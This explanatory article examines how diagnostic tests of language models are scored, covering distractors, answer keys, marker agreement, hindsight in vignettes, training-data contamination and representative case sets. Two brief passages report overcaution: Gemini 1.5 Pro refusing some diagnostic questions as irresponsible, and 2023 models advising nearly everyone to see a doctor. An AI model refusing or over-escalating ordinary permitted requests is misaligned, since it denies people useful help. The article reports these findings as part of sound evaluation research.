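Suppose that the rest of the case made cancer 60% likely, an ulcer 30% and everything else 10%, and that the added details were three times as common in people with ulcers as in people without them. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an ulcer would rise to 56% and the chance of cancer would fall to about 38%. "Ulcer" would then be the best answer but would be marked wrong. A lower score on a misleading version is clear evidence of bad reasoning only if the rest of the case still outweighs the misleading details.

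Doctors, like GPT-5.4, may be fairly good at discounting a patient's own theory. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes a study in which 25 physicians watched filmed consultations with various complications. They were most likely to dismiss a patient's wrong suggestion or emotional outbursts, but they missed more key information when two complications occurred together.

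### Open diagnosis and newer models

A joke about a migraine may mislead a model less in an open-ended vignette, where migraine is not listed as an option. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended questions. The drops in performance on open-ended diagnosis that Schmidt's and Gourabathina's teams found came from plausible clinical findings, patients' behavior and changes in style or gender, not from jokes or a neighbor's illness. Subtracting 17.9 points, or any other figure from MedDistractQA, from a model's vignette score would therefore be a mistake.

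More capable models tend to lose less accuracy when a case includes distracting details, and reasoning seems to help. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the small open model Qwen3-8B lost 13.1 points on MedDistractQA when it answered immediately and 7.5 in its built-in reasoning mode. Prompting it to think step by step hardly helped, and it still lost 12 points. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that read medical images. Adding unrelated old reports, such as one for a knee X-ray, lowered the accuracy of every model, but frontier models lost the least.

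Recent models can still be misled, as GPT-5.4 was by false assertions, but resisting a false claim is a different task from ignoring an irrelevant detail, such as a neighbor's migraine. In 2026, Hong and colleagues ran MedDistractQA only on open models with at most 27 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading systems. Their results show that irrelevant details still distract small models, but not how much they distract the best models of December 2026.

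## What does a score against one expected diagnosis mean?

A score such as "86% correct" depends on how the researchers marked the answers, as well as on the model and the cases. Suppose two models read the vignette about the woman with the sore temple and aching jaw, where the expected diagnosis is giant cell arteritis. Model A ranks migraine first, giant cell arteritis second and a jaw joint disorder third, and adds that she should see a specialist today because her sight dimmed. Model B replies only "giant cell arteritis".

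Suppose the researchers also have a checklist of six conditions, and the answer key marks which ones a doctor can rule out so far. She can rule out a broken jaw and bacterial meningitis, but not giant cell arteritis, migraine, a jaw joint disorder or a small clot in the eye's blood supply.

| Marking rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match: the first answer must be the expected diagnosis | Fails | Passes |
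| Top-3 accuracy: the expected diagnosis must be among the first three answers | Passes | Passes |
| Graded closeness: a list gets more marks the nearer it comes to the expected diagnosis | Full marks | Full marks |
| Whole list, one mark for each condition correctly included or left out | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Whole list, all or nothing | Fails | Fails |
| Marks for reasoning | Some, for explaining why her sight makes this urgent | Few or none |

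Model A's reply fails on exact match but passes on top-3 accuracy. The better scoring rule depends on the purpose of the test. If an app shows patients a single diagnosis, the first answer matters most. If a doctor uses a model to remind her of diseases she hasn't considered, a correct diagnosis listed second is nearly as useful as one listed first.

Even exact-match scoring requires judgment. If the expected diagnosis is giant cell arteritis, a doctor would accept "temporal arteritis", an older name for the same disease, but a program that compares spelling would mark it wrong. "An inflamed blood vessel" is true but vague, and graded scales give partial credit for answers like this.

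The scoring rule can change published scores a great deal. In *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 put the final diagnosis first in 41% of 70 difficult cases and somewhere in its list in 70%. *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro* (2024) reports smaller gains, of 7 to 8 percentage points, when the first three answers counted instead of only the first. In that study, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer six of the 324 questions on the grounds that a diagnosis would be irresponsible, and the researchers marked these as wrong.

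Two scoring rules can also lead to different conclusions about which model is better. *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 included the final diagnosis in 48% of its lists, statistically significantly less than the 64% for GPT-4 in an earlier study. The difference between the models was not significant on a five-point scale of closeness. The researchers also counted DeepSeek-R1 as incorrect in two cases where the patient had two final diagnoses and it named only one.

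### Twenty-one models and 29 cases

In April 2026, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*) found that language models fail at differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. This widely reported figure came from an all-or-nothing scoring rule. The team tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. The newest included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, all of which are now behind the best models.

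The 29 cases came from the public website of the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Independent experts write the cases, and other experts review them. Each case unfolds in steps, with questions about the differential diagnosis, which tests to order, the final diagnosis, treatment and some miscellaneous topics. The reader has to select every correct option. The models were given each case in the same order, with their earlier answers included. They received the next batch of information even if their differential was wrong.

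Medical students matched each free-text reply to the options in the MSD answer key, with one student per reply. The team ran every case three times on each of the 21 models and counted 16,254 responses to 258 questions.

Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, which seems to conflict with the headline because the two measures were scored differently. Accuracy gave partial credit, while the failure rate counted every question that a model had not answered "fully correctly". A commentary on Peter Attia MD, a physician's website, presents both measures together, and Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, gives the accuracy on final diagnoses.

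| Measure | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with partial credit | About 75% | Over 90% |
| Fully correct answers | Under 20% | Over 60% |

The press release contrasts correct final diagnoses "more than 90% of the time" with failed differentials more than 80% of the time. It appears to take one figure from each row, which makes the contrast look larger than it is under either rule. It also says that all the models failed more than 80% of the time, whereas the paper's text describes the failure rates as "often exceeding 0.80".

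### Why a good list can fail

All-or-nothing marking can produce a high failure rate on questions with many options, even when a model judges most options correctly. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right on about 20% of questions (0.85¹⁰) and fails the other 80%. At 75% accuracy per option, the failure rate exceeds 80% with only six options.

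Real mistakes aren't independent. If a model made all its mistakes on a few very hard cases, 85% accuracy could mean a failure rate as low as 15%. If it instead made one or two mistakes on every ten-option list, the failure rate would be 100%. So you can't tell from the failure rate alone whether a model makes one small mistake per list or has no idea what might be wrong with the patient.

The rule also favors final diagnoses over differentials. A model that identifies the single right answer has ruled out every other option at once, but to produce a differential it must decide on each condition separately.

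Differential diagnosis was still the hardest task when answers could earn partial credit. In the team's regression, accuracy on differential diagnosis questions was 8 percentage points lower than on the reference category (by elimination, questions about which tests to order) and 21 points lower than on final diagnosis questions. The 8-point gap is modest, but all-or-nothing marking can't explain the much larger gap with final diagnoses.

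Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them. In an earlier study, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023) gave one point per correct decision on 36 MSD cases. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 60.3% on differentials and 76.9% on final diagnoses. Accuracy on differentials has since improved by about 15 points but is still well behind accuracy on final diagnoses, and the persistence of this gap supports Rao and colleagues' conclusion.

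Another explanation is that the models list reasonable differentials that differ from the key by a condition or two. The differential questions in the 2023 study ask which conditions "cannot be eliminated", and the answer depends on how unlikely a disease must be before a doctor dismisses it. One doctor might keep a clot on the list at a 3% probability and another might drop it. A model could also fail by listing too many conditions, which is the opposite of settling on one. Some of the marks ChatGPT lost on tests and treatment in 2023 were for unnecessary recommendations. The published failure rates combine omissions with extra answers, so they can't show which explanation is right. Separate counts of the two kinds of error would do much to settle the question.

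No clinicians answered the questions. Rao and colleagues state that they did not design the study to allow comparison with humans, so the claim that clinicians handle this stage better comes from outside their data. Most doctors' lists might also fail under the same rule.

Two other features of the study push the scores in opposite directions. The team left optional reasoning settings and web search off, and describes the results as a baseline, not the best the models could do. But the cases and their answers were online, so the models may have seen them in training. Prior exposure might help more with a final diagnosis, which is a single fact that is easy to memorize, than with a list of conditions to tick, though nobody has tested this.

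### What the PrIME-LLM score adds

Rao and colleagues also introduced a summary score called PrIME-LLM, meant to reward models that do well at every stage. They plot a model's accuracy on the five kinds of question along five spokes of a wheel, join the points, and divide the area of the shape by the area for a perfect model. If the spokes are evenly spaced and the accuracies are *a* to *e* in order around the wheel, the score is (*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*)/5.

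A model with the same accuracy on all five gets the square of that accuracy as its score. Squaring spreads scores out, so 81% becomes 0.66 and 90% becomes 0.81. PrIME-LLM scores run from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. Most of this wider spread could come from the squaring, although Rao and colleagues present it as evidence that ordinary accuracy hides important differences. PrIME-LLM and ordinary accuracy rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

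The reward for balance is also unreliable. Here are three invented models with the same average accuracy:

| Accuracy on the five spokes, in order | Average | PrIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 50%, 50% | 80% | 0.65 |
| 100%, 50%, 100%, 50%, 100% | 80% | 0.60 |

The score is the area of a radar chart, so it depends on the order of the spokes, which is arbitrary. The model with two weak categories side by side scores higher than the perfectly balanced one, while the model with the same weak categories further apart scores lower. In the order the paper uses to label its chart, the models' two weakest categories, differential diagnosis and diagnostic testing, are neighbors. Five separate percentages would be more informative than the area.

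### Who sets the answer key

Experts write the expected diagnosis for an MSD case, physicians proposed the ones for the Nantes vignettes, and a published hospital case usually uses the diagnosis its doctors finally reached. The score measures agreement with those people. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) points out that in medicine "there is often no single correct answer".

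Markers can apply an answer key reliably even if other doctors might often dispute it. In 2023, two people independently entered ChatGPT's replies into the MSD website's own marking system and had no discrepancies. This suggests that they entered the data accurately, but they would have agreed even if the key were wrong.

A team can check an answer key by giving the cases to doctors who haven't seen it. The 44 doctors who diagnosed Babylon's vignettes left the expected disease off more than a quarter of their lists of possible diagnoses. Some of those omissions were surely mistakes, so the doctors would have rejected the key less often than that if they had seen it. The team could then ask the doctors to compare their answers with the key and say which the text supports better.

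All-or-nothing marking magnifies disagreement about the key as well as models' errors. Suppose a good doctor agrees with the key on 95% of individual options. If her disagreements are independent, she agrees with the whole key on a ten-option list only 60% of the time, so she would fail 40% of differentials without doing anything her colleagues would call a mistake.

Scoring how close a diagnosis is to the expected one avoids a sharp cutoff between right and wrong, but it requires more judgment from the markers. Two reviewers using such a scale gave the same score to 66% of GPT-4's lists in an earlier evaluation, 78% of Llama 3.1's in the comparison of the two models, and 72% of DeepSeek-R1's. Even a one-point difference counts as a disagreement here.

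### People and models as markers

Language models can mark thousands of replies cheaply and tend to be consistent, but they can be consistently wrong. In *Optimizing ChatGPT's Interpretation and Reporting of Delirium Assessment Outcomes* (2024), ChatGPT and human experts applied a rating scale for delirium, a sudden state of confusion, to five vignettes. They all put every patient in the right category, four above the threshold for delirium and one well below it. The experts' totals for the first patient ranged from 12 to 17, while GPT-4 gave 15 on all five attempts. If the right total were 14, GPT-4 would have been wrong by one point all five times.

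Model markers can also be systematically lenient, as they were in Afrasyab's study of missing information. Judging those replies took more interpretation than matching a diagnosis to a key, so the bias may be smaller for exact match. A simple precaution is to have doctors mark a random sample without seeing the model's marks, then report how often the two disagree and in which direction. If the model accepts 5% of wrong answers as right, a two-point difference between the systems under test may come more from marking errors than from the systems themselves.

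### Agreement when almost every mark is high

Researchers often summarize agreement between markers with kappa. This is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could have. Kappa can be very low even when markers rarely disagree. In the invented example below, two doctors mark 100 replies from a strong model and 100 from a model whose replies vary in quality. They decide only whether each reply deserves full marks.

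| | Strong model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors give full marks | 91 | 46 |
| Both take marks off | 1 | 46 |
| The doctors disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The doctors disagree on eight replies in each column. Each doctor gives full marks to 95 of the strong model's 100 replies, so they would agree about 90% of the time even if they assigned those marks at random. Perfect agreement would therefore beat chance by only about 10 percentage points, and the eight disagreements remove most of that margin. When scores bunch near the top, the intraclass correlation coefficient also falls, as it probably did for o3 in the Nantes study.

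A low kappa still matters when most marks are near the top of the scale, because readers can't use the marks to tell which few replies are bad. The two doctors in the example took marks off nine replies between them but agreed on only one. The 92% agreement makes the marking look more reliable for picking out bad replies than it is. Publishing the full table of marks with both statistics lets readers see what happened. A team can test whether the markers recognize bad answers at all by mixing in replies from a weaker model or replies with deliberate errors.

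### How many cases a score needs

Even with a perfect key and perfect markers, a score from a small set of cases is imprecise. A model that gets 26 of 29 cases right scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 96%. For a model that gets 155 of 180 right, or 86%, the interval runs from about 80% to 90%. Narrowing it to about two points either side would take more than 1,100 cases. These intervals also assume that the cases are a random sample of the kind being tested, which is rarely true of a teaching collection.

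Comparing two models is more precise when they read the same cases, because the cases on which they do equally well cancel out. Suppose one model gets 155 of the 180 cases right and another gets 162. If they differ on 15 cases, the second model is right on 11 of them and the first on four. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 12% of the time by chance, so the second model's lead of almost four percentage points is weak evidence that it is better.

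Running the same case several times does not add cases. Three runs of 29 cases produce 87 replies, and if a model gives the same answers every time, 26 right becomes 78 right. Treating the 87 replies as separate patients would narrow the confidence interval to between 81% and 94%, even though the repeat runs involved no new patients. When the correlation between runs of the same case is 0.8, 87 replies carry about as much information as 33 single cases.

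In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, the general practitioner Susana Manso García counts the more than 16,000 responses among the strengths of the 2026 study, but notes that its cases are public, its markers were students and its new score has not been widely validated. The large number of responses helps in comparing kinds of question across many models, but it helps much less in generalizing to other illnesses, because every response concerns one of 29 patients. Grok 4's PrIME-LLM score of 0.78 has a published range of 0.77 to 0.79, but that range comes from three runs on the same patients, and a different set of 29 cases could have changed the score much more.

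The study's comparison of reasoning models with others has a related problem, because its significance test counted each model three times. The average PrIME-LLM score was 0.76 for models that their developers had optimized for reasoning and 0.67 for the rest. The two groups had 11 and 10 models, but the test used all three runs of each, giving 33 and 30 scores. The difference is large enough that it would probably survive a test that counted each model once. But the reasoning models also tend to be newer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

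Repeated runs are still worth doing because they measure how much a model's answers vary. Researchers then have to choose how to combine the runs, and that choice is another scoring rule. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a particular case right on each run. Over many sets of three runs, its average score is 60% if researchers take the mean, 65% if they take a majority vote, 94% if one correct answer is enough and 22% if all three must be correct.

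### What the reporting guidelines require

Several recent guidelines cover the details a reader needs to interpret such scores. Under one of them, TRIPOD-LLM, from Gallifant and colleagues, researchers should report the markers' qualifications, the instructions they were given and how closely they agreed whenever marking calls for judgment. Researchers should also report how well any automatic measure matches human evaluation.

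In the CHART statement, *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, the CHART Collaborative (2025) asks researchers to define the reference standard, say whether the markers knew which chatbot they were marking, and explain how they chose the sample size. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) deal most directly with repeated runs in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*. They ask researchers to report how many attempts they made, how they combined them and why they chose that method, and whether the test cases were available online. The newest of the group, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), has 44 items, including one on the risk that test cases were in the training data.

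These rules govern disclosure, so a weak study can follow them all. A team can satisfy CHART by naming its answer key and explaining why it used 29 cases, without having another doctor check the key or adding more cases. Rao and colleagues followed STROBE, a general checklist for observational studies with no items specific to language models, but they also reported their number of runs, their single marker per reply, and the possibility of training on public cases.

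Many studies disclose less than that. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) checked 23 studies of kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM and found that they often didn't report how they set up and prompted the model, and seldom shared code. Newer studies are starting to use the guidelines. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (2026), for example, completed a TRIPOD-LLM checklist. The CHART group has promised to review its schedule for updates by the end of 2026.

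## How do written cases differ from the patients who arrive?

A vignette score may poorly predict performance in a clinic, even with a fair answer key and a thousand cases, because written cases differ from real patients in ways that better marking can't correct. Whoever wrote the case of the woman with the sore temple already knew that she had giant cell arteritis. A language model may have read her case, or one very like it, during training. Her disease might account for one in thirty test cases, whereas a family doctor could see hundreds of patients with headaches before seeing one with it.

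### What a writer who knows the answer puts in

When a woman arrives with a headache, her record might say only "headache, three weeks". Someone who writes up her case after the diagnosis will include her jaw pain and dimmed sight, and will probably leave out the sore knee she talked about for longer. Hindsight here means information or wording included in a case only because its writer knew the diagnosis.

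Researchers build many tests of diagnostic AI from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write after working out what was wrong. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, November 2026) measures how much easier this hindsight makes the cases. Its audit, HINDAUDIT, uses 27,489 emergency admissions to one American hospital, covering 50 common kinds of diagnosis but excluding injuries and mental disorders.

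For the main comparison, the team prepared four texts about each patient in 1,053 of these admissions. They gave the texts one at a time to four small open models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Phi-4), which ranked the 50 diagnoses for each text.

| Text | What it contained | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint only | Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
| Presentation-time text | Sex, complaint, vital signs, pain score and urgency rating from the triage record, plus allergies, past illnesses and family history | 25.4% |
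| Benchmark-style summary | An AI-written account of the illness before hospital, drawn from the later record | 39.7% |
| Discharge history | The history section of the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The models were correct about 14 percentage points more often with the summary, and about 20 points more often with the discharge history, than with the presentation-time text.

The team had already excluded any summary that stated the diagnosis. When it also deleted diagnostic terms from every text, all the scores fell by a few points, but the gaps stayed at about 15 and 20 points. Zhu and colleagues give an invented example of what such a filter misses. The triage record describes a 68-year-old woman complaining of weakness. The later summary adds two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for a painful knee. It does not mention bleeding from the gut, but a reader with some medical knowledge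 will think of it at once.

The team found these gaps while exploring the data, after completing its planned tests. Those tests checked whether simulators that invent results for tests a patient never had would produce laboratory results pointing more strongly to the diagnosis if they were told it. Telling them made almost no difference. Since exploratory findings often fail to hold up, the team repeated the comparison on 1,091 other patients, after setting a rule that both gaps had to be at least 5 points. They were 11.1 points for the summary and 18.1 for the discharge history. This replication makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the new patients came from the same hospital, so it doesn't show that the gaps would be as large elsewhere.

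The size of these gaps also depends on the prompt. With different instructions, one model's gap was 10.0 points for the summary and only 7.1 for the discharge history. All the models were far weaker than the best models of December 2026. A stronger model might infer more from a sparse triage record, which would narrow the gap, or make better use of the clues in a summary, which would widen it.

Six models that could also order up to eight examinations, and see the real results, still did better with the later texts, by 7.2 points for the summary and 12.5 for the discharge history. But their ranking hardly changed. Either kind of text might therefore lead to the same choice of model, but the summaries would overstate how often a model would be right when a patient first arrives at the hospital.

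### Why the gap is an upper bound

Part of the gap is hindsight, and the rest is ordinary history that somebody could have taken on arrival. A doctor who met the woman with weakness would ask about her bowels and her medicines, and might well hear about the black stools within a few minutes. The hospital database has no doctors' notes from that first conversation, so the presentation-time text contains nothing about the current illness beyond the main complaint. It also leaves out the patient's medicines. Zhu and colleagues can't separate the effect of this missing history from that of hindsight, so they call the gap an upper bound on hindsight.

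Even the bound is slightly uncertain, because the past illnesses in the presentation-time text came from the discharge summary. Some hindsight may therefore have entered the comparison text as well and made the gap smaller. But adding the past illnesses barely raised accuracy over the complaint alone, so the effect is probably slight. Settling the question would require admission notes written before anyone knew the diagnosis.

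### Vignettes written from scratch

Zhu and colleagues tested only texts from hospital records, so their figures don't apply to the Nantes vignettes or any other set that doctors wrote from guidelines and memory. It would be wrong to subtract 14 points from a vignette score to correct for hindsight.

A vignette may fit its diagnosis more neatly than a discharge summary does, because its writer can give the patient every textbook sign. A discharge summary has to describe a real patient, who may have had an unusual form of the disease or two diseases at once. A vignette writer who wants to provide enough history for a diagnosis also includes the decisive details, so the scores can't show how a model would do before anyone had found them.

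Knowing the answer can also make a case seem clearer to its writer than it is. *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes* (El-Osta, Webber and colleagues, 2022) used 139 vignettes that British general practitioners had written with "the condition in mind", each with up to three possible diagnoses. Three other general practitioners then read the cases without the answers. Their first choices matched the writers' first choices in 72, 81 and 74 cases, or a little over half. Counting matches anywhere on the list raised agreement to about 80%.

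The team merged the two groups' answers into a new key and used it to mark Healthily, a symptom checker whose maker funded the study. The same Healthily advice on where to seek care was right 43.3% of the time by the original key and 61.9% by the merged one. Part of that rise may have come from basing urgency on the most severe diagnosis on the list, where the original writers had used the most likely one.

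El-Osta and colleagues conclude that vignettes are largely unsuitable for comparing symptom checkers, which goes further than their evidence from one set of cases and one product. The evidence does show that when a writer builds a case from a chosen disease, other doctors may not reach that diagnosis from it. To test directly for hindsight, researchers could ask two writers to write a case from the same recording of the first five minutes of a consultation, tell only one of them the eventual diagnosis, and see whether models do better on that writer's version.

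### The polish of published cases

Published cases are also better written than most medical records. In *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, Reese, Danis and colleagues (2024) describe the case records in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as "almost literary", with comprehensive details in a logical order. They estimate that writing one from ordinary notes and test results would take many hours, if not days.

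In July 2023, they gave GPT-4 the opening presentation from 75 of these cases. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 38.7% of cases, but in only 10.7% when software had reduced each text to a plain list of signs and symptoms. The software had also lost information, such as family history and current treatments, so the following month the team restored these details by hand and tested a newer version of GPT-4. It included the correct diagnosis in 13.3% of cases with the fuller lists and 21.3% with the original prose. These early results were unstable, since the newer version did much worse than the older one on the same prose.

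Some facts were probably still missing from the fuller lists, so Reese and colleagues can't tell whether style or content made the difference. In the hindsight audit, Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite the presentation-time text as a flowing narrative, and accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, which suggests that style alone does little. The choice of facts in a polished case may help more than the writing does.

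### Cases the model may have read before

A language model can do well on published vignettes without knowing much medicine if its training data included them or the websites and textbooks they were drawn from. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* reports that the 45 symptom-checker cases used to test ChatGPT in late 2022 had been public since June 2015. For *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, three physicians compiled a set of vignettes entirely from medical websites and teaching material, including preparation material for the US licensing exam.

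Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models, so they look for signs of memorization in the models' output. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed 12 models only the answer options from 2,576 multiple-choice questions in three medical sets and asked them to reconstruct each question. Another model judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. In these tests, run in September 2026, Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and the weakest model 9.3%.

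| Average accuracy of the 12 models | Questions the model could reconstruct | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|
| With answer options | 88.4% | 81.0% |
| Without answer options | 62.9% | 48.4% |

The difference is twice as large without the options, a format closer to an open-ended vignette. But the 14.5 points can't simply be attributed to memory. A model can sometimes infer a question from its options, since four diseases of the temple and jaw suggest a patient with a headache. The successful reconstructions recovered on average only 18.5% of the original's words, so the models were seldom reciting. Questions that are easier to answer may also be easier to reconstruct.

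For every model, more than half of all the questions were ones it answered correctly with the options but couldn't reconstruct. Recall of whole questions therefore seems unlikely to account for most of the score, although a model may have seen a question that it can't reconstruct.

Other researchers test whether models can reproduce a report's exact wording, which would suggest they had seen it before. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, models received the title and first sentence of published case reports and had to supply the second. The sentences they wrote were little like the real ones, and the models also failed to name the journals or authors. Li and colleagues cut hospital scan reports in half and asked models to continue them. Because all such reports use stock phrases, they also compared each continuation with an unrelated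 report as a control. Two proprietary models matched a few short runs of text in the right report and none in the unrelated one. The longest match was twelve tokens (words or parts of words), which could still be standard phrasing. Li and colleagues conclude that they could not tell whether these models had seen the reports.

None of these tests would detect a model that could no longer reproduce the sentences of a case but still linked its unusual combination of findings to a particular disease. This hardly matters for a common disease, because much of medical knowledge consists of such links. It matters more for a strange case whose text would lead most doctors to a different diagnosis.

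### Rewriting and withholding

Rewriting a published case makes recall less likely if a model has memorized the exact wording. It helps less if the model has retained the gist, because the new version has to keep the facts that the diagnosis depends on. The Nantes team therefore reduced the risk of recall by rewording its textbook cases, but did not remove it.

Using only cases published after a model's training cutoff is safer, but their dates need checking. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) collected 1,372 skin disease case reports that were meant to have first become public in 2025 or later, after the training cutoff of every model it planned to use. A date check found that 96 of them (7.0%) had been public earlier, some as preprints. Further checks left 893 reports, which a language model had rewritten as vignettes without the published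 diagnosis. Using new cases protects against a model having seen them in training, but the vignettes can still reflect hindsight, because the doctors who wrote the reports knew the diagnosis when they chose what to include.

New cases are also safe for testing only for a limited time. A report from early 2025 could safely be used to test a model trained on text up to 2024, but a model released in late 2026 may well have been trained on it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore renew the cases in *LiveClin* twice a year. The first edition has 6,605 questions about 1,407 recent case reports, and the best of 26 models got 35.7% of the cases right in early 2026. The new cases may be harder than those in older tests, so this low score doesn't show that exposure had inflated the older scores. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compares *New England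 Journal of Medicine* cases from before and after a model's cutoff. That comparison has the same weakness unless the two groups are equally difficult.

Keeping cases private, as the Polish team did, protects them for longer, but the review *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* calls on researchers to publish their vignettes so that others can check the results. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend keeping some questions private, releasing new ones on a fixed schedule, and separately scoring those published after a model's training cutoff. If researchers assigned equally difficult cases at random to the public and private portions, a model that did much better on the public ones would probably have done so partly because it had seen them.

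### Why the proportions matter

A set of realistic cases can still include an unrealistic share of emergencies. A third of the 45 symptom-checker vignettes were emergencies. In El-Osta and colleagues' audit, 32 of the 139 cases were emergencies, if cases that needed urgent care count as emergencies. By comparison, triage software rated 7.1% of 3.17 million contacts with Germany's on-call medical service as emergencies (Seidel, Steiger and colleagues, 2026, *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*). People use that service for problems that seem urgent but not immediately life-threatening, so the share among a family doctor's patients may be even lower.

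Including extra emergencies is sensible, but it makes a tool's alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in a clinic. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients if a tool flags 90% of emergencies (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of other cases unflagged (its specificity).

| Share of emergencies | Emergencies flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
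| 50% | 450 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 82% | 50 |
| 7.1% | 64 of 71 | 186 of 929 | 26% | 7 |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 8% | 2 |

Where 2% of patients have an emergency, staff would deal with about eleven false alarms for every real one, and might start to ignore the alarms. Yet the tool's overall accuracy falls only from 85% in the top row to 80% in the bottom row. The absence of an alarm also becomes a more reliable sign that a patient has no emergency. Among patients without an alarm, 50 of 450 have an emergency in the top row, compared with 2 of 786 in the bottom row.

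If researchers report sensitivity and specificity separately, any clinic can redo this calculation with its own share of emergencies. The calculation assumes that both percentages hold for the clinic's patients, but they may not. A vignette usually describes a heart attack with the typical signs, while a real patient may call it indigestion. The mix of patients matters as well as the mix of diseases. El-Osta and colleagues assumed that nobody in their vignettes was pregnant or had a long-term condition such as diabetes or high blood pressure, and the people who typed the vignettes into the symptom checker were told to answer as nonsmokers who took no medicines.

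### Sampling cases from the people who need advice

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that researchers should draw their test cases from the situation to which they want to generalize, an approach he called representative design. It preserves how details occur together in real life. For example, chest pain and breathlessness most likely mean a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old. A researcher who changes only the patient's age may create a case that rarely occurs or one that has a different correct diagnosis.

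In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to people deciding whether to see a doctor. They collected 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023 on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They then drew 45 at random, with quotas for each type of complaint based on what people enter into a symptom checker. They corrected typing errors and added metric units but otherwise left the patients' words unchanged. Two physicians agreed on how urgently each person needed care.

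The team compared this set with the 45 older vignettes. Average accuracy in judging how urgently care was needed rose from 48.9% to 67.8% for 12 symptom checkers, and from 57.8% to 67.6% for five language models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Laypeople scored about the same on both sets.

For the language models, the rise seems to come from case mix. The published figures fit a new set with two emergencies, 30 cases for a doctor and 13 for self-care, whereas the old set had 15 of each. The models got 95.3% of the doctor cases right but about 6% of the self-care cases, because they told nearly everyone to see a doctor. With equal numbers of each kind in the new set, the models would have averaged about 50%, lower than on the old vignettes. The symptom checkers would still have averaged about 66%, so case mix doesn't explain their improvement.

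The rankings also changed. The Drugs.com symptom checker dropped from first place to seventh after adjustment for the difficulty of the cases each program answered. Each set had only 45 cases, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance.

The RepVig set represents users' complaints better than the older vignettes, but it is a poor test for emergencies because it contains only two. The team also excluded posts with too little detail to judge the urgency, such as a single sentence about foot pain, and posts of more than 1,000 characters, whereas a doctor can't exclude such patients. Kopka and colleagues want researchers to draw new cases for each use rather than adopt these 45 as a standard set.

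### Vignettes with weights

Seidel and colleagues try to keep both the rare cases and the true proportions. They drew 50,000 assessments at random from a year of German triage records and used software to group those with similar questions and answers. An algorithm produced one typical set of answers for each of 514 groups, which together covered 96.8% of the sample, and GPT-4.1 turned each set into prose. Groups normally needed at least 30 assessments, but the team kept smaller ones if they contained only emergencies.

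Each vignette's weight is the number of assessments it represents, so a mistake on a vignette that represents 300 assessments counts ten times as much as a mistake on one that represents 30. Researchers can therefore test many unusual cases and still estimate how many callers a tool would misdirect.

Using one typical case for each group of patients leaves out the minority within it. If a group of people with back pain is 60% women, its typical patient is a woman, and no case represents the men. Women made up 57.4% of the sample but 70.9% of the weighted vignettes. The share of cases that could wait more than 24 hours fell from 14.0% in the sample to 7.7% in the weighted vignettes. Changing the patient's sex altered the triage software's advice in only three vignettes, but Seidel and colleagues warn against assuming that sex would matter as little for diagnosis.

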